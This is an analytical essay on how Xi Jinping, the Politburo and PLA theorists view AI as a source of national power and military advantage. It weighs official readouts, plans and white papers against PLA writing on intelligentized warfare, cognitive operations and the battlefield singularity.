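# How Chinese leaders and the People's Liberation Army view AI as a military and strategic factor

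## What the question means and which Chinese sources can answer it

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of state strategy for about a decade. The term first appeared in the country's five-year plans in the thirteenth, which ran from 2016 to 2020. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session devoted to AI in October 2018 and returned to the subject in April 2025. Over the same years, theorists in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have written a great deal about AI and war. Analysts abroad disagree about whether Beijing thinks AI could decide a war or settle the balance of power with the United States, or sees it mainly as a very useful industrial technology.

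### Three meanings of "decisive"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "decisive", which covers at least three separate beliefs.

In sense (a), AI decides who wins battles. Wang Li, a researcher at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, argued in 2017 that the first power to achieve a technological breakthrough can dictate the rules of warfare and stay dominant in future wars, and that China must therefore pursue "disruptive technologies" such as AI. Wang's employer makes military electronics, so he had some reason to promote the technology. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) summarizes his argument along with dozens of others from Chinese military writing.

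In sense (b), AI is a leading source of national power. Xi Jinping, who heads the Party, the state and the armed forces, took this position at the 2018 study session. According to *General Secretary Xi Jinping Guides the Development and Governance of AI* (Zhang, Sun and Gong, 2026), he called AI a strategic question for China's chance to seize a new industrial revolution, a strategic technology leading that revolution, a strategic lever in global technology competition, and a strategic resource for raising productivity. All four descriptions concern technology and the economy, and none mentions battle.

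In sense (c), the first state to reach a very advanced AI gains a lasting lead. This usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as humans across most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which is far more capable. The idea is common in Silicon Valley, but the evidence that Chinese leaders share it is more indirect. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the April 2025 session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described a growing sense among Chinese leaders that the United States means to race to AGI and gain "a decisive strategic advantage over China". A leader could believe this about American intentions while doubting that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting lead.

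Someone can hold one of these three beliefs without the others. A colonel may hold (a) without (b), expecting drone swarms to decide the next battle but still thinking that national power rests on factories and population. Somebody else may find today's AI unimpressive but think that the first superintelligence would decide everything. Holding (b) without (c) is also an ordinary position. In his July 2026 Shanghai speech, *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System*, Xi (2026) grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a "new engine" of world growth. Those technologies made countries powerful, but they also spread to latecomers. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, read the 2025 session the same way, as a sign that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with Washington by getting AI into wide use, without winning a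 race to AGI.

### The PLA's three stages

PLA writers have their own terms for sense (a), based on three stages of military development. Mechanization means engines and heavy weapons, with the tank as the standard example. Informatization means networks, sensors and data. In a 2013 book, the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, gave the example of cyberattacks, which can paralyse an enemy's chain of command without destroying any of its tanks.

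Intelligentization, the third stage, means building AI into weapons, command, logistics and training. For example, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the same academy argued in 2019 that human reactions are too slow for air and missile defence, so the command system itself should have the authority to act. PLA theorists use the term "intelligentized warfare" for the kind of war they expect once AI is used throughout the force.

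The stages overlap, and official policy since 2020 has been to develop all three together. PLA authors disagree about how new the third stage is. Iida found that some compare it to the arrival of gunpowder or steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called it "the highest form of informatized warfare", which sounds more like an upgrade. An officer can therefore use the word "intelligentized" constantly without believing that AI will fundamentally change war.

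### Who decides

Very few people's beliefs matter directly. The Politburo generally meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and check progress on earlier goals, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). A smaller Standing Committee ranks above it, and the Center for Strategic Translation notes that this committee's agendas rarely become public.

Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that by October 2026 purges had reduced the CMC to two people, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whom the Party had just promoted to the Politburo. Zhang's other post is in the military's internal discipline body. At the very top, then, what "the military leadership" believes about AI now depends on what Xi believes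 and what Zhang tells him.

Everyone else can advise the leaders but has no vote. The Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University write theory and teach senior officers. Civilian scholars sometimes brief the leaders directly, as Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, did at the Politburo's 2025 study session on AI. The Politburo turns to the PLA for lectures on military subjects. According to *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, the Academy of Military Sciences supplied the experts for all but one of the military topics in the mid-2000s. Since 2023, the military lecturers have come from that academy once and from the Central Military Commission's own staff twice.

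### The sources, from most to least authoritative

| Source | Who stands behind it | What a reader can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xi's speeches and the readouts (official summaries) of Politburo sessions | Xi and the Party's central offices | The line that officials must follow, and when it changes |
| Party congress reports and five-year plans | The Party leadership; the legislature also adopts the plans | Priorities for the next five years |
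| Defence white papers | The government's information office | How Beijing describes war and its own forces in public, including to foreigners |
| *PLA Daily* | The CMC's Political Work Department | The military's line in editorials; the range of permitted argument in signed articles |
| National Defense University textbooks | The university | What senior officers learn |
| Military journals | Editors and individual authors | What specialists propose and worry about |
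| Think-tank and university experts | The experts themselves | Arguments that may or may not reach a leader |

Higher-level documents carry more weight, but they are vaguer and often older. The general secretary reports to a Party congress once every five years, and Xinhua's *China's top political advisor calls for efforts to study, implement principles* (2026) puts the next congress in the second half of 2027. The congress report now in force therefore dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its call for unmanned, intelligent combat forces is authoritative, but it can't be a judgment on the AI of 2026.

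White papers are most useful when compared over time. In 2015 the government wrote that war was evolving faster towards informatization. In 2019 it added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The comparison shows that the official view changed between 2015 and 2019, but not how much anyone expected from intelligentized warfare.

*PLA Daily* needs more care because foreign commentators often quote it as the voice of the military. It is the CMC's official newspaper, and the commission's Political Work Department owns and runs it, according to USC Libraries. But in January 2019 it published an article in which Li Minghai of the National Defense University imagined AI eventually making strategic decisions with no human involvement. Three months later, Yuan Yun and colleagues argued in the same paper that humans must keep the final say on strategy. The two views cannot both be the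 PLA's position. A signed article in the paper is useful evidence that the censors found an opinion acceptable, but it doesn't show that the PLA endorses it.

Books need similar sorting, partly because two institutions publish books titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, neither of which is binding policy. The National Defense University's version is a core textbook for senior officers on how to plan and conduct wars, and the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* recommends the 2020 revision as a guide to what the PLA tells its own people. The Academy of Military Sciences publishes a new edition of its version only about every 15 years. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* calls that version "generally authoritative" and warns that officers who publish grand theories often speak only for themselves.

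Even with these sources, there is little evidence on the most important point, which is how new weapons affect Chinese campaign planning. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, complained that authoritative sources on the subject hardly exist, and that analysts end up inferring strategy from "woefully outdated doctrinal texts".

### How a readout is made

Readouts of Politburo study sessions rank highest among the sources. According to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a briefing from the National University of Singapore, a session lasts about two hours, with 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of discussion and ten of closing remarks, usually from the general secretary. The Party's Central Policy Research Office picks the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval.

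The lecture also reflects official preparation, not just one expert's unguarded opinion. *Inside the Politburo's Collective Study Sessions* (Tanaka 2007) summarizes a Chinese magazine's account of how lectures were prepared under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Ministries spent about three months on a lecture, sometimes with rival teams writing competing drafts. The Party's General Office and Policy Research Office cleared the final text, which the lecturer had not necessarily written. That account is nearly twenty years old and practice may have changed, but the Singapore briefing also describes months of joint work, and adds that Xi has replaced many of the scholars with officials.

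Afterwards the state news agency, Xinhua, issues a report, which is usually the fullest account the public gets. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Stresses at the 27th Politburo Collective Study Session* (2026), on the July 2026 session about military modernization, is typical. It reports that Sun Zheng of the CMC's Strategic Planning Office gave a lecture and made suggestions, and that the members listened carefully and held a discussion, but it does not include any of his suggestions or anyone's questions. The rest paraphrases Xi, including one sentence on gradually building an "intelligentized" military system.

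The line about careful listening is standard wording. *Collective Study Sessions of the 20th Politburo*, a Party register on People's Daily Online that runs to April 2026, repeats it almost word for word for all twenty lectures, on subjects including AI, employment and the history of border regions. If the two-hour timetable still holds, a readout covers roughly the last ten minutes of the meeting. There is no public record of any doubts about AI that a Politburo member raised in the half hour before that.

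Translation also makes the sources harder to interpret. Many foreign readers know the 2025 readout through CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Graham Webster, who edited the *Forum*, pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* in Xi's call for "safe" AI can equally mean "secure", which suggests a rather different worry to an English reader.

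Xinhua, by contrast, printed Xi's Shanghai speech in full, but Xi was addressing foreign guests. He spoke of shared prosperity and keeping AI under human control, and did not mention military uses. Thirteen days later, he asked for an intelligentized military in front of the Politburo. The two statements are consistent, but anyone who relied on the Shanghai speech alone would get the military question badly wrong.

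### From authorized text to private belief

An authorized text shows what position an institution has taken, but not what anyone in it believes. Chinese leaders have several reasons to speak about AI that have little to do with their beliefs. The Center for Strategic Translation argues that the Party chooses topics for Politburo study sessions partly to signal priorities to officials across the country. The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP Politburo Holds Its First Collective Study Session for 2020* (2020) ties the sessions to a propaganda effort to portray Xi as a policy expert and great thinker. A leader might well call AI "strategic" only to get provincial governments to buy more software.

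Omissions from official texts are just as hard to interpret. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in Webster and Loke's collection, noticed that the 2025 readout did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. She thought the leaders did not want to emphasise these subjects, at least for an outside audience and "perhaps in their own thinking as well". We cannot tell from the readout whether the omission reflects their own thinking or only what they wanted outsiders to see. From the same few paragraphs, Loke concluded that Beijing was not running an AGI race, while Triolo concluded that for Xi it was "game on for AI supremacy". Both are careful readers of Chinese policy, and a closer reading of the text is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

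The official position matters whatever Xi privately thinks, because ministries and military units have to act on it. Some texts are better evidence of belief than others. An officer who tells other officers that the PLA is not ready for AI is more credible than a company researcher who promises that AI will revolutionize warfare, because the officer gains little by saying so and the researcher may gain a contract.

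Actions are a useful check on statements because they usually require giving something up, whereas calling a technology "strategic" requires almost nothing. If PLA leaders hold (a), they should be moving money to military AI from something else, and purchasing records should include working systems as well as studies and prototypes. If Xi holds (c), the state should be concentrating scarce computing power on the most advanced models, even if that leaves less for ordinary business use. China's reactions to pressure, especially to the American restrictions on advanced AI chips since October 2022, show what Beijing will give up to keep its access to the technology. This evidence is ambiguous too, since a government might want the same chips for factories, weapons or AGI.

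## What Xi and the Politburo have said about AI

The evidence that China's leaders see AI as a leading source of national power, sense (b), comes from nine years of documents. The earliest is a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The latest are Xi's Shanghai speech and the readout of the Politburo session on military modernization, both from July 2026. The leaders' view of what AI is for stayed fairly stable over that period. They largely discuss civilian and military AI in separate documents, which makes it harder to tell how much they expect from AI in war.

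### A plan to lead the world by 2030

The State Council opened its plan with competition between countries. It wrote that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries were treating it as a way to raise their competitiveness and protect their security (DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). It concluded that China had to make AI a matter of national strategy and build a "first-mover advantage". The plan then turned to the economy, calling AI the "core driving force" of a new industrial transformation, and then to society, including an ageing population and, more politically, systems that would detect shifts in the public's mood and help to maintain "social stability".

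The planners wanted China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. They also set targets for the core AI industry, which was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. According to Zhang and colleagues, the core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the one for 2030. The comparison only holds if officials still count the same companies as they did in 2017.

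"First-mover advantage" is about as close as the leadership's public texts come to sense (c), a lasting lead for whoever is first, but it isn't very close. The planners wanted China to be early in theory, standards, products and companies, which would bring the usual benefits of an early start in an industry. Their 2030 goal is a place in a ranking, and they describe no threshold beyond which other countries could never catch up. They also promoted open-source sharing and international research, which suggests they didn't expect the winner to take everything, although a country that is behind has its own reasons to favor openness.

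The plan openly lists "military-civilian integration" as one of its six main tasks. The State Council wanted AI to support command and decision-making, military simulation and defence equipment. It also wanted civilian researchers to join defence projects, and defence technology to flow back to civilian firms. The plan covers all of this in one paragraph, though it is detailed enough to include smart pastures, fisheries and orchards. A government would naturally write less about weapons than about farming in a public document, so the short treatment is weak evidence of how important defence was to the State Council.

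The planners acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". Chinese officials had identified chips as a weakness five years before the American export controls of October 2022.

### The 2018 study session

On 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the 2017 plan came out, the Politburo held its first study session on AI. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University. Gao also sat on the committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), so the leaders were hearing from someone already committed to the policy.

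At this session, Xi called AI "strategic" in four ways, in phrases that Chinese officials often quote. The word is weaker evidence of AI's importance than it may seem, because Party leaders call many things strategic. In his report to the Party congress a year earlier, Xi had called talented people "a strategic resource" for staying ahead in international competition, almost the same wording he then used for AI. (CSIS, a Washington think tank, publishes that report in Chinese and English side by side.)

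At the same session, Xi said that AI was deeply affecting the economy and society, and also "the structure of international politics and economics". This less famous sentence is better evidence for sense (b), because it comes closer than any of his other published remarks on AI to saying that the technology shifts power between states. He also compared AI to the lead goose of a flock, meaning that progress in AI pulls other industries along.

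Most of Xi's requests concerned the economy. As China's economic growth slowed, he wanted AI to provide new sources of it. He wanted scientists to push into the "no man's land" at the frontier, China to control "critical and core" technologies, and companies to use the country's large market and vast data. He then listed many public uses for AI, from schools, hospitals and elder care to policing and government decision-making.

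Xi told officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", safeguard national security and keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wanted research on the legal and ethical problems. The readout contains nothing about the PLA or national defence. The leaders must still have had some interest in military AI, because the State Council had included defence in its AI plan the year before, and Xi had already raised the subject in front of the whole Party.

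### Intelligentization enters the military texts

The congress report of October 2017 did mention military intelligentization, though secondary accounts disagree on this. The Chinese text in CSIS's edition has the phrase 加快军事智能化发展, "speed up the development of military intelligentization". The official English version reads "speed up development of intelligent military", which may explain some of the confusion, since a researcher searching for "intelligentization" would miss it.

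The phrase is one item in a long sentence that also covers new combat forces, realistic training and joint operations. Xi set no date for intelligentization, though he did for mechanization (2020), a broadly modern military (2035) and a world-class one (mid-century). He also told the armed forces to remember that "technology is the core combat capability", but he was talking about technology in general.

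In July 2019, the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon". NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, took the line as a hint that Beijing had become aware of a new form of war. The language was only partly new. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* notes that the previous edition, from 2015, had already described weapons as becoming "intelligent". The 2019 edition applied the word to warfare itself.

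The government was much less enthusiastic in the paragraph after that line. It admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It also warned of "technology surprise" and a widening generation gap. The white paper presents AI as one of several technologies, alongside quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the Internet of Things, that might leave China further behind. This sounds more like worry about missing a change in warfare than confidence that AI will bring victory. The government was writing partly for foreign readers and had a motive to sound modest about its forces, but it could have done so without listing the PLA's unfinished work in such detail.

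By the congress report of October 2022, one phrase had become three. The official English text, which the Beijing Municipal Government (2022) carries on its website, includes the following:

- The PLA should develop mechanization, informatization and "the application of smart technologies" together. The last of these is the official translators' wording for intelligentization.
- It should "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".
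- It should study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it.

In the third instruction, Xi told officers to study the "laws" of war, which in Party writing are regular patterns that a commander can learn and use. The instruction suggests that he thought the PLA did not yet understand this kind of war very well. The pairing of "informatized and intelligent" also leaves open whether AI creates a new type of war or improves the current one, a point on which PLA authors disagree.

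Between 2017 and 2022, the leadership paid steadily more attention to military AI and clearly expected it to change how wars are fought. This falls short of sense (a), because a technology can change how both sides fight without deciding who wins, and neither the white paper nor the two congress reports say that AI will do so.

### What changed between 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its second session on AI on 25 April 2025. Since the first, ChatGPT had been released, the United States had restricted chip exports to China, and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had drawn worldwide attention a few months before the second session.

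| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen of Peking University, an adviser on the 2017 plan | Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition |
| Self-reliance | "Critical and core" technologies in Chinese hands; no mention of chips | High-end chips and basic software by name; a complete domestic system of hardware and software |
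| Application | Industry, plus a long list of public services | Industry and scientific research, with help from taxes, government purchasing and shared data |
| Risk | "Potential risks"; research on law and ethics | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response; faster lawmaking |
| Defence | Absent, though Xi mentions national security once | Absent, as is national security |

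Xi's 2018 and 2025 remarks on AI differ most clearly on chips. In 2018 he spoke of core technologies in general, and in 2025 he told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, called the 2025 passage bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and good news for its Chinese competitor Huawei.

Xi also admitted that China still had shortcomings in basic theory and key core technologies. The Chinese readout printed by Sinocism includes this sentence, but CSET's widely used translation omits it and goes straight to the call to "face disparities head-on". Readers of the CSET version learn that Xi saw a gap but not where he saw it. The omission matters because the sentence shows how long some of these problems have lasted. The State Council named basic theory and high-end chips as weak points in 2017, and eight years later Xi still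 listed two of the old problems while claiming a "leap" in China's overall AI strength.

The choice of translation also affects how ambitious Xi sounds. CSET translates his aim in AI as to "win superiority", while Sinocism has "gain the advantage". The Chinese word, *youshi*, is an ordinary term for an advantage of any kind. "Superiority" makes the sentence sound more like a plan to dominate, and closer to sense (c), than the original requires.

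Xi had already stressed application in 2018, when he wanted development "guided by demand and driven by the market", and in 2025 the idea moved into the headline. He added a call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research and speed up discovery in every field. This fits sense (b) well, since a tool that accelerates all the sciences would add to a country's strength in many areas at once. But "paradigm shift" is a flexible term. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, the collection of expert comments that Webster edited, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute noted that a *People's Daily* article from the month before had used it for both redefining "the boundaries of human wisdom" and upgrading traditional industries.

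Contributors to that collection disagreed about how much of the 2025 message was new. Toner was struck by how little it had changed, given how much the technology had. She saw the choice of lecturer as further evidence of continuity, because Zheng does not specialise in the areas of AI that were then booming. Loke also saw continuity, with the state keeping a "pivotal but measured" role and leaving breakthroughs to the market even after DeepSeek's success. But Triolo saw the message as a direct response to American pressure, and thought the leaders probably regarded falling behind in AI as "an existential threat".

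Analysts were similarly split over risk. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement so far of concerns about AI safety, and expected new regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, agreed that the leadership had never before called the risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a document. But they pointed out that Xi had already asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018. Xi also gave no examples of the dangers in the speech. They concluded that it "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

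The wording of the 2025 readout supports Toner, Wagner and Zhou's reading better than Triolo's. Nearly everything in it has a counterpart in 2018, usually in milder form. Triolo relies mainly on events around the meeting, and "existential" is his word, not Xi's. He may still be right about the mood at the meeting. If American pressure had made the goal more important without changing it, the readout would probably look much as it does, with the same aims as before and a more specific list of what China must be able to make for itself.

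In 2025, Xi said nothing comparable to his earlier remark about AI and the structure of international politics, which is some evidence against a steady rise in ambition. He spoke instead of AI as an "international public good" and of helping developing countries catch up. By then Washington was openly treating AI as a contest with China, so Xi had good diplomatic reasons to leave the remark out.

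### The five-year plans and the Shanghai speech

China's five-year plans show how the state's aims for AI have changed. The 2021–2025 plan, according to Zhang and colleagues, listed "new-generation AI" among seven frontier fields for research. The current plan, for 2026–2030, calls for the full implementation of AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy and government. Every ministry is now supposed to use AI, which the state treats as a general source of strength, much as governments treat electricity and roads.

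The PLA's own news site carried this account of the plans on 15 July 2026. The article praises how Xi has guided China's AI and contains nothing about defence.

Two days later Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), is more reflective than the readouts. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. He called AI an accelerator for the shift to new sources of growth and said it was moving from the digital world into the physical one.

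He also went further on risk than he had in 2025. Near the end of the Chinese text, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against *shikong*, "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. He had raised the worry in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She saw no clear sign that the leaders share foreign AI safety researchers' worries about systems with the wrong goals.

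Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, offered a different explanation in the same collection. Lu argued that officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant while Chinese models were well behind. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has to talk about the dangers to be taken seriously as a leader. If Lu is right, Xi's stronger language on risk partly reflects confidence in Chinese AI. Either way, his warnings about loss of control imply that he considers AI powerful, but not necessarily that he thinks it will settle the balance of power.

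The speech does include a practical example of using AI to gain influence. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also welcomed the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xi presented these as a contribution to the world, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, saw a bid to make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology and to compete with the United States over global rules. She thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, but she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success.

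Xi also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He didn't name a country, but the complaint fits the American chip controls. His objection is slightly at odds with the State Council's 2017 plan, which listed protecting national security among its reasons for developing AI.

### One sentence on an intelligentized military

The Politburo session of 30 July 2026 covered military modernization during the new five-year plan, so its readout is the best recent evidence of where AI stands among Xi's military priorities. The lecturer, Sun Zheng, came from the planning staff of the Central Military Commission (CMC), whereas a university professor lectured at each of the two AI sessions.

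Only one sentence in Xinhua's Chinese readout deals with AI. In it, Xi calls for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies", further development of the network information system that links the forces, and "gradually" building an intelligentized military system. The readout does not use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

The sentence on intelligent technology comes fairly late. Xi first reviews the military's achievements since 2012, then turns to loyalty, so that the gun "always" obeys the Party, and to corruption. The sentence appears in the next part, on combat capability, and he finishes with cooperation between the armed forces and civilian authorities. Xinhua's shorter English version, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), moves combat capability ahead of loyalty and corruption and leaves out civilian cooperation.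 Foreign readers therefore reach the intelligentized military sooner than Chinese officials do.

The order is weak evidence that Xi ranks AI below loyalty. Loyalty comes first in this kind of document whatever the leaders think about technology. The congress reports of 2017 and 2022 also put Party control of the armed forces before the passages on fighting.

The passage on corruption is more informative, given that purges have since left the CMC with two members. Xi asked for better supervision of "major projects" and for guarantees of their quality, capability and integrity. These projects would presumably include large purchases of AI-enabled weapons. If Xi doubts that the military spends its money honestly, he has a reason to be cautious about military AI, however useful he thinks it is.

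The placement of the sentence on intelligent technology, in the paragraph on combat capability, suggests the opposite. Xi begins that paragraph by calling combat capability the basic aim of modernization and the standard for judging it. The sentence on intelligent technology comes next, before training and testing. The only military technologies he singles out are unmanned and intelligent systems and the networks that connect them. He does not mention missiles, ships or nuclear weapons. That is a fairly strong endorsement for such a short readout.

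"Gradually" does not necessarily mean that Xi has become less impatient, even though the 2017 report, the 2019 white paper and the 2022 report all used "speed up". Those texts were about developing intelligent capabilities, while this one is about building a whole military system around them, which nobody can do quickly. The change may even be a step up in ambition. The word does make it less likely that Xi expects AI to decide a war within the next few years, because a leader who expected that would probably not be content to have an intelligentized force arrive gradually. The readout does use "decisive" once, but in a call for "decisive progress" on modernizing the armed forces as a whole.

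### National power more than battle

The record supports sense (b). The best evidence is the commitments that accompanied the word "strategic", more than the word itself: dated targets in 2017, two Politburo sessions on AI alone, a growing role in three successive five-year plans and an appearance by Xi in Shanghai. Xi has presented AI as a way to raise productivity, speed up science, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and win influence abroad. All of these add to national power, and most do so through the economy.

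Support for sense (a) is thinner. The leaders expect AI to change warfare and want the PLA to prepare for it, but in these texts they do not say that the side with better AI will win. The only support for sense (c) is talk of "first-mover advantage" and seizing the initiative, which Chinese officials could use about any important industry. Xi may have gone further in private, but in public it is PLA theorists, not Xi, who have argued that AI will decide battles.

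## The PLA case that AI will transform war

PLA theorists make the most forceful Chinese case for sense (a), the belief that AI decides who wins battles. In *Minds at War*, the American analyst Elsa Kania quotes military academics who expect AI to overtake firepower and information and become "the most critical factor in determining the outcome of warfare". Most PLA authors claim less, but they largely agree on why AI should matter, and *PLA Daily* has given them ample space to explain their reasons. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) counted 967 *PLA Daily* articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in 2018, and 2,513 in 2025.

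### From too much data to losing the initiative

The theory starts with a problem the PLA partly created through informatization, which filled the force with networks and sensors. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found that the PLA then struggled to process and use all the data. Satellites, drones, radars and undersea sensors send back more every year, and officers also want to mine what people post online. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Koichiro Takagi, 2025) found the same complaint in the military theory that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023. The newspaper was still printing this complaint in November 2026, when *Grasping the Characteristics of the Intelligentized Evolution of Combat Systems* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, 2026) said that the force can now collect data in real time, but that processing it by hand holds the whole system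 back.

AI is meant to turn this data into options for the commander. Software first merges the reports into one picture of the battlefield. It then estimates how likely the commander's plan is to succeed, flags the risky parts and proposes changes as units move or take losses. PLA researchers learned some of this from American work. According to Kania, they closely studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to generate courses of action for commanders and predict the results. Its designers hoped to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle".

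This decision cycle is the OODA loop, a model by the American colonel John Boyd in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then starts again. If one side takes ten minutes to do this and the other takes two, the slower side will be acting on a situation that has already changed. PLA authors use Boyd's English acronym in Chinese texts, and Sheng and colleagues want to build AI into the loop so that the whole force decides faster.

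A quick decision gains little if the order then passes slowly down a chain of command. Sheng and colleagues therefore want commanders to write rules in advance on when a machine may fire, how far its authority extends and how it cooperates with others. Within those rules, huge numbers of "micro decision centres" would sense, judge and act on their own. The writers Takagi read compare such groups to flocks of birds and colonies of bees, and expect them to show an intelligence that no single machine has. Some propose specific uses, such as having unmanned craft take control of the deep sea and attack ships from below, which would let a weaker navy challenge a stronger one. In Iida's summary of the PLA literature, unmanned systems do most of the fighting at the front, while humans move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns.

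An army that relies on human staffs would struggle to respond to such an attack. It would have to get its own AI and, as Sheng and colleagues put it, use intelligence to defeat intelligence, or it would lose the initiative.

Sheng and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that the side that learns faster will widen its lead the longer a war lasts. They argue that a traditional force keeps roughly the strength it started with, while an intelligentized force improves between fights by feeding combat data back into its software. A contributor to War on the Rocks also concluded that the PLA's ultimate goal seems to be adapting faster than its opponent. In the earlier steps of the theory, AI helps whoever has it. The claim about long wars fits sense (a), because a modest lead in AI grows until it decides the war.

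### The enemy's mind as a target

If the side that makes better decisions wins, then worsening the enemy's decisions is as useful as improving one's own. PLA authors call this cognitive domain operations, which aim to influence what people perceive, believe and are willing to do. The targets range from a country's leaders and commanders to its whole population.

Many of the methods come from advertising. Takagi found PLA authors who want to study people's online behaviour, as Western companies do with browsing histories and shopping records, and send each group the messages most likely to influence it. They compare information to ammunition, which has to fit the target. They would use large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) to analyse public opinion and write disinformation, and would manipulate recommendation algorithms to put deepfakes in front of the right people.

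Other ideas are much more speculative. Major General He Fuchu, a vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences, predicted that "the human brain will become a new combat space" and expected weapons that interfere with people's consciousness. Kania also describes PLA research on brain-computer interfaces, which some authors hope will one day link commanders' brains in a network. Wu Haitao, a researcher at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, admitted that this technology is "far from mature".

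Companies already use the advertising methods, so this part of the theory needs no breakthrough in AI. But persuading a country at war to give up is harder than selling products, and PLA authors offer little evidence that the same methods would work. They also worry about becoming targets themselves. Kania noticed a persistent anxiety about "color revolution", the Party's term for popular uprisings that it blames on foreign influence.

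### The battlefield singularity

If each side speeds up in response to the other, combat may eventually become too fast for people to follow. Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing called this point a "singularity" in an article on the PLA's news website on 18 March 2016. Chen wrote that the human brain would no longer be able to keep up with events, and that people would have to hand "most of the decision-making power" to very capable machines. The translation is from *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the American defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

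Chen borrowed the word from debates about AI, where "the singularity" usually means the moment when AI surpasses humans and starts to improve itself beyond our understanding. A battlefield singularity only requires machines that are roughly as good as a human staff and faster, so an officer can believe in one without expecting superintelligence.

According to Kania, Chen also expected human commanders to keep ultimate authority. He thought they would move from being "in the loop," where they approve every action, to being "on the loop," where they supervise the machine and can stop it.

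The timing of Chen's article was probably linked to the victory of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the ancient Chinese board game Go. AlphaGo had completed its 4–1 win three days earlier. PLA institutions took the result seriously. On 2 April, *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, published a summary of a workshop at which participants from the academy and the PLA's two leading universities discussed the match and what it meant for command. That August, the CMC's Joint Staff Department called on the PLA to use the "tremendous potential" of AI in planning and command.

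PLA authors saw AlphaGo as proof that a machine could do work very like a general's. In a June 2017 *PLA Daily* commentary, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) writes in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that its thinking on AI was influenced "not by a war but by a game".

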